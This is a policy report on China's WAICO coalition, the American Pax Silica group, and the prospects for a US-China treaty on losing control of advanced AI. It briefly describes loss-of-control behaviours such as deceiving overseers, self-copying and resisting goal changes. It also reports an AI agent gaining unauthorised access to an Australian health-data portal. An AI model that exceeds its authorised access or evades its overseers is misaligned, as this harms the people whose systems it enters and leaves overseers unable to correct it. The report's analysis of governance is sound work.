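# A Chinese-led AI coalition and the prospects of a US-China treaty on loss of control

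## The two questions and why they are linked

The United States and China train nearly all frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Each has also begun to recruit other states to its own plans for the technology. The United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition on chips, minerals, energy and computing, in December 2025. China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which a group of states founded in Shanghai in July 2026. The idea of a US-China agreement to keep advanced AI under human control is now also on the agenda of President Donald Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, who plan to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026.

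Could China lead an AI coalition that rivals the American one, and could the two countries negotiate a treaty against losing control of advanced AI? The answer to each question bears on the other in complicated ways, even though the first looks like a question about power and the second like a question about safety.

### Loss of control, and why it crosses borders

Loss of control means humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", according to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). It is a concern because developers train a model instead of writing out its behaviour line by line, and training can leave it pursuing something they did not intend. If such a model can also deceive its overseers, copy itself to other computers or resist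 changes to its goals, switching it off may not work. Experts disagree widely about whether loss of control will ever happen on a large scale. Some think that monitoring would catch the misbehaviour in time, or that AI will never develop the necessary abilities. Others take seriously the possibility of outcomes as bad as human extinction.

Smaller failures have already happened. In June 2026 an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself using software tools) belonging to the American company OpenAI gained unauthorised access to a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached both public and non-public files. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), OpenAI did not notify the agency that runs the portal until September. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the delay utterly unacceptable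 but the impact "relatively minor", because the agent had seen aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data.

Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* describes three degrees of loss of control: deviation, bounded and strict. The Medicare breach belongs to the lowest degree, since nothing in the Australian government's account suggests that OpenAI could not have stopped its agent. The case is useful here because the damage fell on a country that had not built the system, and whose government did not know for about three months that anything had happened.

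Any country can forbid its own laboratories to build AI they could not control and still be harmed when a foreign system gets loose on shared networks. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the United States and China each run a programme with a 10 per cent chance, independent of the other's, of a disaster that harms both. If both continue, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 per cent. If one stops, the chance falls to 10 per cent. The country that stops gives up any commercial and military benefits of its programme, yet a little over half of the danger remains. Unilateral restraint therefore reduces the risk, but each government would prefer the other to be the one that stops.

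Public statements follow this pattern fairly closely. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump has repeatedly said the nation that leads on AI "wins" and has warned that regulation could let China overtake the US. In the same month, Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown on safety grounds. He wanted to keep the American limits on chip sales to China, but granted that "global pacing will require cooperation with China".

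### How much of frontier AI the two countries hold

Frontier models need very large numbers of specialised chips, so the distribution of computing power, or compute, is a fair guide to who could build them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026, from customs records and production data, that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself.

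Other published figures look inconsistent with these, mostly because they measure different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts by ownership and gives Chinese companies just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, a share that had fallen over time. That count leaves out smuggled chips, which by Epoch's median estimate made up about a third of China's compute. Including them would raise the share to about 8 per cent. An older Epoch AI estimate, for May 2025, gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15 per cent, but it covered only clusters of linked processors. The 15, 10 and 5 per cent figures are therefore not comparable and don't show a trend.

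Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind about 1.6 million and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Epoch's median estimate of the computing power smuggled into China is 660,000 H100 equivalents. If that is a third of China's total, the whole country had about 2 million, not much more than OpenAI alone. This comparison is rough because the smuggling estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

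China has a tenth of the world's compute but counts as one of two leaders because it uses its chips to train frontier models. Countries other than the United States and China together have more compute than China, about 18 per cent on Epoch's October figures, but train very little at the frontier. The writer Dror Poleg, working from Epoch's database of notable models, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of the estimated compute used to train frontier models. Taiwan still matters a great deal, because a single foundry there makes the chips that provide almost all of the computing power behind notable models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

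If compute is a rough guide to danger as well as to power, the equal 10 per cent risks in the example above understate the American share. Most of the present danger would come from American laboratories, so an American halt would remove more of it than a Chinese one.

### Where the questions meet

The two questions are usually linked because China's support from other states affects its bargaining power. If China can get many states to back its rules, an American-led group cannot set global rules alone, and a treaty needs Beijing's consent. Otherwise, Washington could bargain from strength or decide it doesn't need to bargain.

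Beijing's consent matters to a treaty on loss of control mainly because Chinese laboratories can build frontier AI systems, which they could keep doing without a coalition. A coalition could help extend the treaty beyond the US and China. An agreement between the two would not by itself cover a data centre in a third country, where a company might train a system it may not train at home, or bind anyone else who acquires the technology. Patricia Kim, in the Brookings essay collection *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, calls rogue states and non-state actors the real wild card, because AI is far more accessible than nuclear technology and much harder to monitor. If China led a coalition, it could offer to bring the other members into an agreement instead of promising only its own conduct.

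Bargaining from strength has its own difficulty. It relies mainly on export controls, which ban the sale of advanced chips to certain countries or require a license for it. In the same Brookings collection, Ryan Hass argued in 2025 that the controls had sped up China's drive for self-reliance and used up leverage that Washington might later want, and that neither side was likely to gain a decisive edge. China's falling share of chip ownership suggests that the American lead, at least in hardware, has held up better than this implies. Pressure also affects how Beijing receives proposals about safety. After Amodei's essay, ABC News reported, China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook. China has an obvious reason to distrust a request for cooperation when the same plan asks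 it to stay behind.

A strong America might also not want a treaty. Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, argues that Washington has no reason to accept international limits on American AI companies, since it could regulate them at home whenever it wanted. But domestic law cannot prevent a foreign system from harming Americans. Chatham House's view is more convincing as a description of how Washington currently behaves, and a weak Chinese coalition would make it easier for Washington to keep behaving that way.

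Two rival groups could make a treaty harder or easier to reach, and it is difficult to predict which. They could deepen the division, because members would buy different chips, follow different standards and share less about accidents, and each leader would worry that a concession looked weak to its own side. Or they could simplify negotiations, because only two leaders would need persuading. The United States and China would settle the main terms, and other states would join later or be pressed to accept them. This report calls that arrangement a two-party framework. It works only if each leader can get its members to go along with the terms, which depends on what kind of group it leads.

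### Four tests of a coalition

In this report, a coalition is a group of states that accept common rules or share resources on AI under a recognised leader. A bloc is a coalition whose members also stay out of the rival coalition. An organisation can have a charter, a headquarters and many members without being either. Four tests help show whether a group is a coalition, a bloc or neither, and they apply to both the American-led group and the Chinese-led one.

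*Goods the leader can share.* States join a coalition for the benefits it offers. Chatham House observes that many countries of the Global South, the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America, care more about access to infrastructure, training data and computing than about writing their own rules. The leader must also be able to withhold these benefits from outsiders, as it can with chips, data centres and loans. A model that anyone can download may win China a good deal of goodwill, but it gives governments no reason to join, since outsiders get it too.

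Membership without obligations is very weak evidence of a real coalition. Stronger evidence would include dues, common technical standards, shared export rules, and some consequence for members that ignore these obligations.

*Exclusivity* matters because a state that belongs to both groups has not chosen between them. A coalition can survive with such members, but it is not a bloc, and two leaders are much less likely to be able to settle matters for everyone.

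A coalition's leader must be willing to make sacrifices for its members, whether by spending money, sharing scarce equipment, or entering disputes on their behalf. China's sacrifice is unusually easy to see. It has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, so every advanced chip it sends to a partner is one that its own laboratories do without.

The tests conflict with one another. Obligations and exclusivity deter members, so a leader that wants more of either has to offer more goods and pay more of the cost. A very large membership may therefore mean that the leader has asked very little of its members.

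### A ladder of agreement

Agreements between the two powers also come in degrees. Four of them matter here, in rising order of what they demand:

1. Dialogue, in which the two sides explain their views and promise nothing. It may be official, or it may take the form of "Track 2" meetings between scholars, former officials and other people outside government.
2. An incident channel, a direct line by which the two governments would warn each other of serious AI incidents.
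3. A political commitment, which is a public promise without legal force.
4. A binding treaty with verification. A treaty binds states in law, and verification is the means by which each party checks that the others keep it.

Countries need not take these steps in order, and they can stop at any of them. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by the Associated Press, said that a formal agreement "may be near impossible", but that Trump and Xi could still create political space by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries. Such an acknowledgment would be a very modest political commitment.

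An incident channel between the two governments also sounds modest, but the Medicare case suggests that it depends on domestic reporting rules, because a government can pass on only what it knows. If a company keeps an incident to itself for three months, its government has nothing to report to the other during that time.

In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents made the best-known political commitment so far, pledging "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". David Edelman, another contributor to the Brookings collection, traces it to careful and often halting dialogue when there was no formal engagement. People outside government kept the dialogue going under administrations of both American parties, and quiet diplomacy then sped it up. Edelman thinks the method could work again for other technologies. The pledge also shows how loose such promises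 can be. Kim describes it as excluding AI from nuclear command and control systems, but the quoted words would still let AI do much of the work leading up to a decision, as long as a human made it. Kim adds that implementation and verification will matter far more than rhetoric, and neither Kim nor Edelman mentions any provision for them in the statement.

A treaty would meet the most resistance over verification. Chatham House holds that China cannot accept provisions that give third parties access to confidential model weights (the trained parameters that make up a model) or to training processes. If that is right, a treaty could not use the most direct way of checking what a laboratory has built. It could still rely on checks outside the model, such as counting chips or monitoring how much power a data centre draws, though these would reveal less. Chatham House expects durable rules, if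 they come at all, to follow a crisis, once doing nothing would clearly cause more political harm than coordinating. In that case, much would depend on which lesser arrangements the two governments already had in place.

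## The World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai

WAICO grew out of the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles that Xi Jinping announced in October 2023. The text, which appears in UNCTAD's *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025), gives development and security equal weight and calls on states to build open and fair governance of AI through dialogue. It also urges developers to keep AI under human control at all times, which is about as close as it comes to addressing loss of control. The initiative had no legal force and created no body to carry it out.

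SESEC is a European project that follows standard-setting in China. Its *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* identifies two of the initiative's principles as the groundwork for WAICO: respect for each country's sovereignty over how it deploys AI, and the development of AI as a global public good under the UN. The sovereignty principle is hard to reconcile with any treaty on loss of control, because such a treaty would give foreigners a say in what a country may build.

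Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai, as China Daily reported in *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). He also presented a thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan. In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Arindrajit Basu (2026) describes the plan as a road map for cooperation on safety, data standards, sustainable development and infrastructure such as data centres. The plan named the UN as the "main channel" for governing AI. Basu finds the proposal for a new organisation "light on logistical and administrative details".

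Xi took up the idea himself at the APEC summit of Pacific economies in November 2025. By June 2026, China was inviting all parties to join, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other states signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, just under a year after Li's speech. That is quick for a multilateral treaty, which suggests the agreement contained little that governments needed to argue over.

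The 2026 conference opened the next day. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) counted official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations. Many governments therefore came to Shanghai without signing. Eight more states signed two weeks later. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists Dominica on 30 July and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam on 31 July. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) confirms the signatures of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam.

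That brought the total to 37. On 9 November the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said there were 38 founding members, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026), which does not name the newest one. Guo included the later signatories among the founders. Recruitment had slowed sharply, from eight states in the two weeks or so after the ceremony to one in the three months after that.

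China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Guo said that China was the first state to ratify and offered this as proof of its commitment to setting up the organisation. Where a treaty requires ratification, a signature mainly signals an intention to join. In early November, then, China was apparently the only one of the 38 signatories to have ratified, and WAICO was still being set up.

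### What the agreement provides

The agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation with its permanent headquarters in Shanghai. Caixin Global describes it as outside the UN system, although the agreement affirms the purposes of the UN Charter. According to SESEC, its two organs are a Council, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council may set up working groups and other subsidiary bodies, and it may admit any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation as an observer. Full membership is open to any state.

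WAICO has three priorities. The first is to build members' capacity in AI through training, joint research, technical cooperation and policy exchanges. The second is to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and to encourage them to build open-source software together. The third is to support the UN, chiefly by helping to carry out the Sustainable Development Goals and the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that UN members adopted in 2024.

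Much about how WAICO will work is still unclear. SESEC reported after the signing that WAICO had yet to settle its leadership and governance. Neither SESEC's summary nor *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, mentions how the Council votes, who funds the organization, how many ratifications bring the agreement into force, or how a member withdraws. In August the researcher Veronika Blablová also noted that little was known about WAICO's funding and functioning. Her comment appeared in *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from CEIAS, a Slovak institute of Asian studies.

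The voting rule affects both China's influence and the strength of any common rules on dangerous AI. If a simple majority of states decides, the other members could in principle outvote China, and common rules could pass over the objections of a few members. If consensus is required, any member, including China, could block a rule it disliked, so common rules would tend to be weak. Votes weighted by financial contribution would favour the largest contributor, probably China, as host and initiator. The withdrawal clause limits the effect of any voting rule, because a member that can leave at short notice need not put up with a decision for long.

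The published accounts of the agreement describe aims for dealing with dangerous AI but no duties for members. The foreign ministry says the organisation will help AI develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", and SESEC's summary adds mitigating risks and promoting trustworthy AI. No account mentions a duty to test models before release, report incidents, limit training or admit inspectors. Such a duty would have been the most striking clause in the agreement, so it's unlikely that the ministry and the outside summaries would all have left it out. If a Chinese company's agent broke into a government portal in Kenya, much as OpenAI's agent did in Australia, nothing in these accounts would require China to tell Kenya.

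Blablová suggests that this is because WAICO treats safety and governance largely as a matter of distributing AI to the states that lack it. Xi warned of a "new historical injustice in AI" and said that AI development should not be a solo performance by one country. Being left behind is a real danger for a poor country, but an agreement on loss of control has to address a different danger, which may grow as more people gain access to powerful systems. According to Caixin Global, Xi also promised that China would improve its own laws and standards to keep AI "safe, reliable, and controllable", but that promise concerns Chinese regulation and gives the other members no duties or rights.

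### Who joined and who stayed away

SESEC's list of the 37 members known by name divides as follows.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (16, counting Russia) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa (13) | Algeria, Cameroon, Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
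| The Americas (5) | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe (3) | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

SESEC cites an estimate by a Chinese government-linked centre for scientific exchange that these countries account for nearly half of the world's territory and population. The estimate is generous, since their populations add up to roughly 3.3 billion, or about 40 per cent of humanity. China accounts for more than two-fifths of that total, and the other 36 countries together have less than a quarter of the world's population.

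Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa are probably the most valuable signatories. All three are large democracies with regional influence, and none depends on China for its security, so their membership makes it hard to dismiss WAICO as a group of authoritarian states friendly to China. Russia adds diplomatic weight and a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, but it would very likely have joined almost any Chinese-led body that excluded the United States. Serbia's signature attracted attention in Europe because Serbia is a candidate to join the European Union.

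India, Japan and South Korea have not signed, and neither has any major Western democracy. The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, the Gulf states that have put the most money into AI, are also absent, and Oman is the only Gulf monarchy that has joined. Nigeria, Egypt and Mexico are missing too, and about three-quarters of African states had not signed by August, which weakens China's claim to speak for the Global South. Thailand is not among the 37 signatories either, although its prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, spoke at the Shanghai conference and welcomed Chinese help against online fraud.

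Membership follows older ties quite closely. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group in which China and Russia are the leading powers, had ten members in 2025, and all but India have signed the WAICO agreement. Of the other members of BRICS, the group of large emerging economies, Brazil, Russia, South Africa, Indonesia, Ethiopia and Iran have joined, but India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates have not. China has gathered many existing partners into a new institution, but it has not yet shown that it can use AI to win over governments that were not already close to it.

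Most members are middle-income or poor countries. Mozambique, Sudan and Togo are among the poorest in the world, though Brunei and Oman are rich from oil and gas. SESEC notes that most members have limited technological capabilities, and China is the only one known to train frontier models.

If WAICO's members agreed not to train dangerous systems, Lesotho's promise would change nothing, because Lesotho could not train such a system anyway. Members other than China could help mainly by refusing to host training that China and the United States had agreed to ban at home. Malaysia, for instance, has large data centres that serve foreign companies. None of WAICO's three work priorities covers such a restriction.

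### What WAICO is for

Xi presents WAICO as a service to countries that have been left behind in AI. In his speech of 17 July, reported in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he called it a response to the Global South and said it would be a milestone in the history of AI. He also made specific offers, which Caixin Global lists. China will provide 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. It will open centres for applying AI with regional groups, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. It will also install its AI weather-warning system, Mazu, in 30 countries.

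The pledge of 1,000 training places a year is small when spread across so many countries. If WAICO's other 37 members received all the places, each would get about 27 a year. That could still matter to a ministry in a small country with a handful of AI specialists. The training would not enable a country to build advanced AI, and Xi did not claim that it would.

Some members seem to want what China is offering. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said WAICO could become a leading global AI institution and proposed that his country host its Central Asian office. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for practical results, including wider access to advanced models and computing power. Blablová thinks the prospect of obtaining AI capabilities is what makes WAICO attractive, and that confusing, fast-changing American policy helps China look like the steadier supplier.

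António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, supported this account of WAICO. He attended the signing, called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, and praised Chinese open-source models as useful to the world. His presence made it easier for governments to join without seeming to pick a side. But he was not committing the UN's members to anything, and his term ends in December 2026. He also asked for mutually recognised standards for testing models, identifying risks and assigning liability, which WAICO has not so far taken on.

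Guterres said in the same speech that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries", and a two-party framework would involve even fewer. Beijing has told WAICO's members that the organisation gives them a voice. If China then bargained privately with Washington over the most important rules, those members could fairly question the purpose of their membership. China could reduce the problem by consulting them first or by limiting the talks to the two countries' own laboratories, but its promise of equal participation would still make a bilateral deal harder to justify to them.

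Critics see WAICO as a means of spreading Chinese standards. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation, argues in the CEIAS collection that Beijing promotes "cyber sovereignty", under which each state governs its digital space largely free of international human rights law, and that it builds parallel institutions to normalise the idea. WAICO can help do this without replacing existing bodies. It can convene governments, train officials, coordinate research and write technical standards, which over time shape what people accept as good practice. Its members can then argue for the same approach in more influential forums.

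Basu expects China to take a similar route through the UN, using WAICO to form a preliminary consensus among its members and then coordinating their positions at the UN. This approach has some precedent. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution that connected AI with sustainable development and national sovereignty. China and Zambia also lead a "Group of Friends" on AI capacity-building, made up of about eighty countries and UN entities. Still, the consensus on the resolution is only weak evidence that other governments have adopted Beijing's view of the state, because governments with very different politics can all want help with AI.

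Basu's essay, published on 21 May 2026, eight weeks before the signing, is now partly out of date. He wrote that developing countries had not backed the new institutions Beijing was proposing, but within ten weeks more than thirty of them had signed up to one. His more general claim has held up better. He argued that developing countries use Chinese products and attend Chinese seminars while also dealing with the United States and the European Union, and that a decade of Chinese and Russian diplomacy on cyberspace suggests few will adopt the state-centred vision wholesale. Signing up to the organisation is consistent with this claim, because members do not have to adopt that vision.

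Others doubt that WAICO will have much power of its own. Blablová thinks it mostly seems to group together projects that China already runs with individual countries, and that it is vague in the same way as other recent Chinese initiatives. She thinks it may serve Beijing more by gaining it partners, standing support at the UN and markets for Chinese AI than by writing principles. Norms could then spread through the infrastructure and models rather than through documents. Even Caster, who wants Europe to take WAICO seriously, calls China's bid for leadership more aspirational than effective so far.

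The evidence up to November favours the doubters, if only because an organisation without settled leadership can hardly have exercised any power. But Caster and Basu are predicting what will happen over the next several years, and WAICO's weakness today doesn't refute that prediction, because a body with no power to compel anyone can still train a generation of officials. The claim that WAICO provides a service is also compatible with their prediction, since training that helps a country regulate AI may also teach it to regulate the Chinese way. Distinguishing these readings would require knowing what the training teaches, and whether members who take it go on to buy from American and European suppliers and vote against China when they disagree.

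Blablová suggests that WAICO could make AI safer if it encouraged stricter testing of the models its members use. She cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were more vulnerable than comparable Western ones to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Buyers have a motive to ask for stricter testing, because they would bear the consequences of a faulty system in a hospital or a tax office. Such testing would mostly catch misuse and unreliable behaviour. It would be less effective against a model that deceives its testers, which is the harder part of the loss-of-control problem.

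### How far WAICO is a coalition

By the four tests set out earlier, WAICO falls well short of a bloc and is not yet much of a coalition. The benefits on offer are real, but few depend on membership. Xi promised the training places to developing countries in general and the cooperation centres to regional groups, most of which include many states outside WAICO. Thailand, an ASEAN member, could use a China-ASEAN centre without joining WAICO.

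The same is true of the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), which describes an action plan that China's main economic planning agency and other departments issued on 17 July. The plan covers eight areas, including better data, easier access to computing power and open-source development. The Chinese government controls who can take part in its programme and could in time use it to reward WAICO's members. So far it has not publicly tied the benefits to joining WAICO.

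Alicia García Herrero, an economist who also contributed to the CEIAS collection, sees WAICO as part of a larger plan to make Chinese open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, the world's default. She adds that the plan leaves Chinese companies with little pricing power, because they cannot charge a lasting premium for models that others can run themselves. If she is right, the companies meant to carry out China's ambitions may struggle to fund them, and the state would bear more of the cost of leading a coalition.

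Membership in the organization is open, and the published record shows no obligations for members. The Council could adopt testing standards later, and it could start by using its power to create working groups.

Nothing in the accounts of the agreement stops a WAICO member from also joining Pax Silica, and cautious governments can attend as observers without committing themselves. This openness is deliberate. Beijing has long preferred partnerships to alliances, and if it had demanded exclusivity it would probably have lost Brazil and Indonesia, the kind of members that give WAICO credibility. But the loose arrangement also means that China cannot negotiate on the group's behalf. It could recommend a treaty on loss of control to the other members and perhaps offer them incentives to sign, but on present evidence it has no authority to commit them.

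China's sacrifices so far consist of money and diplomatic effort spent on a headquarters, some training and a weather-warning system. These projects are cheap for a country of its size, and none diverts a significant number of advanced chips from Chinese laboratories. Hun Manet's request for models and computing power is more demanding. China can provide the models at almost no cost by pointing Cambodia to a free download, but providing computing power would mean giving away a resource that China's own companies are short of.

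## Pax Silica, the American-led coalition, and the countries between

The United States has built its coalition around advanced chips and the materials used to make them, the goods China finds hardest to share. Seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The name combines the Latin word for peace with silica, the raw material for silicon. According to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, the coalition aims to secure AI's supply chains, from critical minerals and energy to semiconductors and data centres.

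In practice this mostly means relying less on China. The Declaration does not name China, but its signatories object to "overcapacity and unfair dumping practices", which are long-standing American complaints about Chinese industry.

Asia Times reported that the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended the launch of Pax Silica without signing, that Taiwan came as a special guest, and that the United States left India out. The UAE and Qatar joined in January 2026, India in February and the Netherlands in June.

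### What the signatories promise

The *Pax Silica Declaration* does not legally bind its signatories. They say they intend to tighten the security of investments, act together against unfair trade, and cooperate in enforcing their own rules on sensitive technology. They also "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology. That access is probably what most of them want, but the word "endeavor" leaves Washington free to refuse it.

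The Declaration creates no council, secretariat or headquarters. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Jeffrey Bean of the think tank ORF America describes a hub-and-spoke model, in which Washington supplements the common text through separate agreements with individual partners. WAICO, by contrast, has a treaty and formal organs, but so far they have little to enforce.

Ten members, the seven founders plus Qatar, the UAE and India, went further on 15 November 2026 by signing the San Francisco Declaration. They agreed on a definition of sensitive technology, a modest achievement but one that common export rules would need. It covers software, materials, components, know-how and production processes whose improper transfer could create economic, military or intelligence risks. The signatories also planned five working groups. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on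 AI security* (2026) describes the declaration as a political commitment that brought no new trade bans or treaty obligations.

The Pax Silica Declaration calls trustworthy AI systems essential to security and does not mention loss of control. At a summit in June, Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, said his government saw danger "through the prism of threats to our critical infrastructure and cyber security", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). That view would cover an AI agent that broke into a government portal, but it might not cover a model that resisted correction inside a laboratory and had not yet attacked anything.

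### The two counts and the two lists

Reports of the June summit give two figures, 24 and 35, which refer to different documents. Helberg said in an interview in Prokerala's *AI security* (2026) that 24 members had joined Pax Silica and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on "AI opportunity". Bahrain, for example, signed the statement without joining Pax Silica.

The second document, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, endorses a "pro-growth regulatory environment", joint research, cross-border venture capital and possible joint exports of AI technology. It requires even less of a government than the Pax Silica Declaration does, which may be why more countries signed it.

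Fourteen states had joined Pax Silica before the summit. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) named nine newcomers: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Panama and the European Commission, which signed for the EU. That makes 22 states and the EU. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) counted ten newcomers that week, which gives the figure of 24 if the EU is counted as a member. ITIF counted 25 by August. Bean counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, which matches ITIF's figure if Taiwan is left out.

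The table sets those 22 states beside the 37 WAICO members known by name.

| Region | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, including the Middle East | 9: India, Israel, Japan, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, UAE | 16, counting Russia |
| Oceania | 1: Australia | 0 |
| Europe | 7, plus the EU: Finland, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, UK | 3 |
| The Americas | 5: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Panama, US | 5 |
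| Africa | 0 | 13 |

Kazakhstan is the only state on both lists, and Reuters found the same in August. However, Kazakhstan Today's *Kazakhstan Becomes Founding Member of Global AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), relying on the country's AI ministry, named Qatar and Egypt among WAICO's 29 original signatories. This is probably a mistake, because the list of 29 is complete without them and matches the count of 12 Asian and 10 African signatories in AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

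The EU is the largest addition since the launch. Its signature and the Netherlands' matter because the Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines that are a bottleneck in chip production. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe still bargains from a weak position because it has no cohesive industrial policy for semiconductors. The EU also regulates AI more strictly than Washington would like. The Pax Silica Declaration does not oblige it to relax its rules, since the language about light regulation is in a separate document.

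### Pax Silica on the four tests

Pax Silica has much more to offer than WAICO, which provides training, common standards and wider access to AI, most of which non-members can also get. Washington controls advanced chips and much of the investment that follows them, and it can withhold both. It has also shown that it will withhold technology from friendly countries. In the month of the summit, the Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, and access returned only on 1 July. Governments that had just been promised access to American technology had reason to wonder how reliable that promise was.

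Pax Silica's funding is uncertain. The State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish how much of that Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. A further $50 million is meant for a system to verify and speed up cargo, starting in Panama. Bean finds few tangible results so far, though he notes that the Panama system could help to track AI chips. Verifying a treaty on loss of control might require such tracking.

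Obligations are weak in both groups. WAICO's members have signed a legal agreement with no known duties related to dangerous AI. Pax Silica's members have made no legal promises, but they know fairly well what the United States expects of them on investment, technology transfer and suppliers.

The sacrifice is smaller for the United States than for China because the United States has far more chips to spare. US partners also face burdens. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reported mass protests in the Philippines against a planned Pax Silica technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields.

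Washington's position on exclusivity has shifted. At the launch, the State Department said that Pax Silica was "not about isolating others", according to The Tribune's *US forms Pax Silica with allies*. By August it had drafted a letter telling the 35 signatories of the joint statement to choose. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," officials wrote in the draft, which Reuters obtained and The Jerusalem Post carried. They added that membership of Pax Silica could not be combined with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft did not mention China, and Reuters could not determine when Washington meant to send it or whether officials would amend it first.

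If Washington enforces such a rule, Pax Silica will become a bloc in the sense used here. For now it is a loose coalition, though the United States would like it to be a bloc.

### Kazakhstan, the state in both groups

Kazakhstan's deputy prime minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica Declaration on 25 June and the WAICO agreement three weeks later. The United States wants Kazakh minerals. According to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026), the country mined about 40 per cent of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 per cent of the uranium received by American civilian reactor operators. In return, Kazakhstan hopes for investment and advanced technology. The two governments plan an economic security zone in Kazakhstan to protect mineral supplies.

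China borders Kazakhstan and is one of its largest trading partners. In The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks* (2026), the Kazakh political scientist Zamir Karazhanov says Kazakhstan wants open and equal access to AI, and so is probably closer to the Chinese approach. He expects American pressure to fail.

Expulsion would also hurt the United States, because Kazakhstan is one of its main uranium suppliers. Helberg suggested an alternative in January, before WAICO existed. Asked about countries with close ties to China, he distinguished minerals from chip manufacturing and said that "different issues raise different levels of sensitivity". Washington could therefore keep buying Kazakh minerals while holding back its most advanced chips. That would avoid a break between the two countries, but it would also show other governments that they can join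 both groups with tolerable consequences.

### India, the United Arab Emirates and Indonesia

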